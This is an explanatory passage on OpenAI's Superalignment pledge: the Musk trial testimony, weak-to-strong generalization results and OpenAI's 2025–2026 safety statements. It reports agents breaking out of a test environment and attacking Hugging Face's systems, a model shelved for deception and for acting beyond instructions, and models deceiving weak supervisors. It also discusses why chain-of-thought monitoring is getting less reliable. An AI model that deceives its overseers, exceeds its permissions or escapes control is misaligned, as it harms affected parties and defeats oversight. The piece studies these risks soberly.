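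Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell as a witness. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her time there. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, because she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfill its mission if nobody did that work.

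During cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute, such as the company got through its deals with Microsoft. She acknowledged that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her position is hard to reconcile with the Superalignment plan, which called for "vast amounts of compute" to run automated researchers. Altman testified in his own defense that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported. Even if he was right, that doesn't settle how much of the compute should go to safety research.

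The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and the Superalignment team. That date is wrong for the Superalignment team, because OpenAI had confirmed its end in May 2024. The article summarizes her testimony rather than transcribing it, so the mistake may not be hers. Campbell was a colleague of the Superalignment team rather than a member, so her testimony is better evidence of the company's general direction than of the team's budget.

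OpenAI's side called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist and OpenAI board member. He testified that it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety" and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, three months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, so he had no experience of the team's disputes over compute. The work he described, including safety training, guardrails and monitoring of released models, mostly concerns current products. Compute for this work would count toward the pledge as Altman restated it in 2024, but most of it would not count under the post's wording.

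On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the legal time limit of two to three years. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that the decision rested on the missed deadline. Musk said he would appeal.

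The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had kept the compute pledge. Musk's claims against OpenAI were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jury found that he had filed them too late. Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

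## Whether OpenAI has since found a solution

OpenAI has not claimed to have found a solution. In statements up to December 2026, it has described controlling superintelligence as an open problem, sometimes more bluntly than in the post. Its researchers have made some measurable progress, though, and the Superalignment team published an early result in December 2023, five months after the post.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

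No superintelligence existed, so nobody could test how well people supervise one. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model, about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, in place of the human supervisor, and GPT-4 in place of the superintelligence.

1. They trained the small model on the correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included.
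3. They trained another copy of GPT-4 on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

GPT-4 might have just learned to copy the small model's mistakes. The researchers hoped it would instead outperform the small model whose labels it learned from, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. They hoped for this because a model that can write complicated code can probably tell, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the small model's labels only have to indicate which question GPT-4 should answer.

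They measured it with a score called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

For example, the small model might get 60 percent of the answers right, while GPT-4 gets 72 percent after learning from the small model's labels and 80 percent after learning from the correct answers. GPT-4 has then recovered 12 of the 20 points between 60 and 80, so the score is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. A score of 0 means GPT-4 did no better than the small model, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it did with the correct answers.

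The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by how much depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above half for the largest students; about 25% with the smallest teacher | A reward for confidence raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when the student was only a little stronger | Teaching through models of intermediate size helped, most of all with the largest students |
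| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The remedy for the language questions was to reward GPT-4 for keeping its confident answers when they differed from the label. With that change, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, even though its teacher was at the level of GPT-2.

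The worst results came on reward modeling, the task closest to real alignment work. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well on it. If a weak supervisor's labels produce a poor reward model, the chatbot is trained to give worse answers. Burns and colleagues concluded that human-level supervision alone would not be enough to align superhuman models and that the field would need "qualitatively new techniques", as Leike and Sutskever had said in July.

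The researchers also used the chess puzzles to test the post's plan to have each AI system align a slightly smarter successor. In their small-scale version, each model taught a somewhat larger one. This worked for chess, where small models had done badly at teaching much larger ones directly. It helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

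Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why even these results might be too optimistic. GPT-4 had not been trained to imitate small models, whereas a future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, and may give its supervisors that prediction instead of the truth. GPT-4's training data also probably included material much like some of the test questions, while a superhuman model's most important knowledge may concern things no human has written down. They also left out the last step of RLHF, so they did not learn whether a chatbot trained against one of these reward models would exploit the reward model's errors. They described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them.

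The design has another limit, which matters more for the post's warning about an AI "going rogue". The experiment tests whether a strong model can answer correctly despite its teacher's unintentional mistakes. GPT-4 had no reason to hide correct answers, so the results reveal little about a model that has a reason to deceive its teacher. Scoring also requires an answer key, and nobody will have one for tasks that only a superhuman model can do.

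Later theory has made the limits more precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But it also finds that the student is limited mainly by the training objective and the teacher. The teacher has to do well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Too much training also makes the student absorb the teacher's errors, as Burns and colleagues had seen when the student was much more capable than the teacher. This is discouraging for the reviewer with a million lines of code, because she is the teacher and may be neither accurate nor well calibrated.

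### OpenAI's later statements

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It added that nobody should deploy such systems without a reliable way to align and control them, which "requires more technical work". The 2023 post had similarly said that OpenAI had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

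Ten months later Jakub Pachocki, who holds Sutskever's old job of chief scientist, went into much more detail in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had just begun to release, was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited methods the company had been working on for a long time.

Pachocki described two main ways of training a model to behave well. In one, developers reward behavior that fits a set of written principles. AI systems now usually do this grading, taking over much of the work human raters did in 2023. In the other, developers shape the material a model learns from so that good conduct comes naturally to it. He found weaknesses in both. Rewards work well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. If developers later train a well-disposed model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can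 learn to distort its reasoning until the goal seems to justify the means.

Rewards failed in a recent case in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pachocki wrote that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. They went beyond what their operators wanted, which is a modest version of what Leike and Sutskever meant by "going rogue", though these agents were not superintelligent.

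Pachocki saw the basic difficulty as the one Burns and colleagues studied, which is how far good behavior in training carries over to new situations. "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization," he wrote, and he thought OpenAI was unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considered checking whether a model is aligned arguably even more important than the methods for aligning it.

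OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. Pachocki reported that the company could rely on this less and less, partly because models have become more capable and work in more complicated settings. He did not think these difficulties were "necessarily insurmountable", and OpenAI was trying to combine the method with monitoring the network's internal activity. But he expected AI progress in general to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people could have in monitoring.

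Pachocki said he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Leike and Sutskever had written only that "we" had no solution. Pachocki's claim covered the whole industry, though he knew less about other companies' unpublished work than about OpenAI's.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found the essay circular, because Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against dangerous AI. The argument has a real tension but isn't quite circular, because the danger he had in mind comes partly from other people's systems, which OpenAI can't make safe by stopping. He added that the need for defenses must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and he wanted outside bodies to enforce safety standards on every developer. But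 he did not give a level of confidence below which OpenAI would have to stop.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the closest thing to an update of the 2023 admission. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to complete recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. This statement was issued in the company's name, while the 2023 admission was made in the names of two researchers. OpenAI promised to slow or stop work that it could not make safe enough. It said that after the Hugging Face incident it had already paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks.

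OpenAI's figures show that such restrictions may do little to slow a company down. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around Astra models, and in the following week the computing capacity they received fell by 59.2 percent in the training work the company tracked. Researchers offset about 85 percent of that drop by shifting to other models.

None of these three statements contains the word "extinction", but the fear of disempowerment is still there, since Pachocki wrote about making sure that humans "remain in control of the future". OpenAI may have chosen milder language for publicity reasons, or because "catastrophic" covers more outcomes, so the change is not evidence that the company now thinks extinction is less likely.

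### A model that failed its tests

Three weeks after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

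This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can catch a badly behaved model, and that the company will sometimes give up a launch because of them. It does little to show that OpenAI knows how to produce a well-behaved model. If the methods behind GPT-6 Astra had been reliable, the next version should not have been too deceptive to release.

That day OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. OpenAI had set much the same standard in the Superalignment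 post's footnote on what would count as a solution.

In *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI wrote, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." The company uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, and it explained where each falls short.

### The automated researcher

Leike and Sutskever's plan depended on building an AI system that could do alignment research, and OpenAI has kept that part of it. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, still lists as the company's first goal an automated AI researcher that would work with its staff on the alignment problem. But the 2023 post described a system for alignment research, while the new one is also supposed to advance AI in general, so it could bring the problem on sooner as well as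 help solve it.

In the autumn of 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an AI assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached the first goal. It described the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

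OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

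Both rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they handed over, so the increase may not be due only to better agents. Success also varied a lot by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

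OpenAI's description of the system as an intern is fair under its own definition, which allows for human direction and sets no success rate. The system finishes about a third of its day-long assignments alone, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September figures had involved at least one human intervention. In the 2023 post, OpenAI aimed for considerably more, a system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher.

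Deciding what to investigate, which Filan had worried about in 2023, is the work the agents do least. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in August, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities. Alignment may also be harder to automate than other AI research. Pachocki wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others, and OpenAI finds alignment difficult to measure.

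In the post, OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The plan was to build an automated researcher early on and have it do most of the alignment work, but OpenAI now expects to have one by March 2028, eight months after the deadline. The company could still get useful help from less capable systems before then, as Leike had always expected.

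OpenAI seems to be putting more people on the problem. EconoTimes reported that the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase in any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff changing fields and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The figure measures working weeks rather than computing power, which the Superalignment team had lacked.

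### How worried the experts are

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on RLHF. In September 2026, as he joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, he told the Financial Times that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control* reproduced the remark and the newspaper's summary that he thought OpenAI was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

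The OpenAI Foundation had appointed him to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company. In its announcement, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem", which is much milder than what he said in his newspaper interview. The interview is unlikely to be marketing, since a company gains little when a new member of its safety committee says it is failing to reduce a catastrophic risk. But he was only just returning after five years away, so he probably based his judgment more on his general view of the problem than on close knowledge of OpenAI's current safeguards.

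Christiano's "very near term" also goes beyond the post, which said only that superintelligence could arrive this decade. Anthropic, the rival company that Leike joined, has been more guarded. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", though it also expected enormous benefits for science and medicine.

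Neither Leike nor Sutskever, who wrote the post, said the problem was solved when he left OpenAI. In his resignation thread of May 2024, Leike wrote that preparing for the next generations of models was hard to get right and that he was concerned OpenAI was not on course to do it. Sutskever sounded more hopeful about OpenAI, but he probably would not have founded Safe Superintelligence if he thought the technical problem was solved. These views predate the models that Pachocki wrote about, so they are a poor guide to how either man would judge GPT-6 Astra.

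The same evidence also supports a more hopeful case. When a weaker model supervised GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-4 could have copied all of its teacher's mistakes, but it didn't copy all of them. OpenAI has since trained a much more capable model, which Pachocki says is also better aligned than the one before. If each generation is easier to trust than the last and helps to align the next, the plan in the post could succeed without anyone finding a complete theory of alignment.

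That case requires alignment to improve faster than the models become dangerous. Pachocki, who reported the improvement, warned that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in intelligence.
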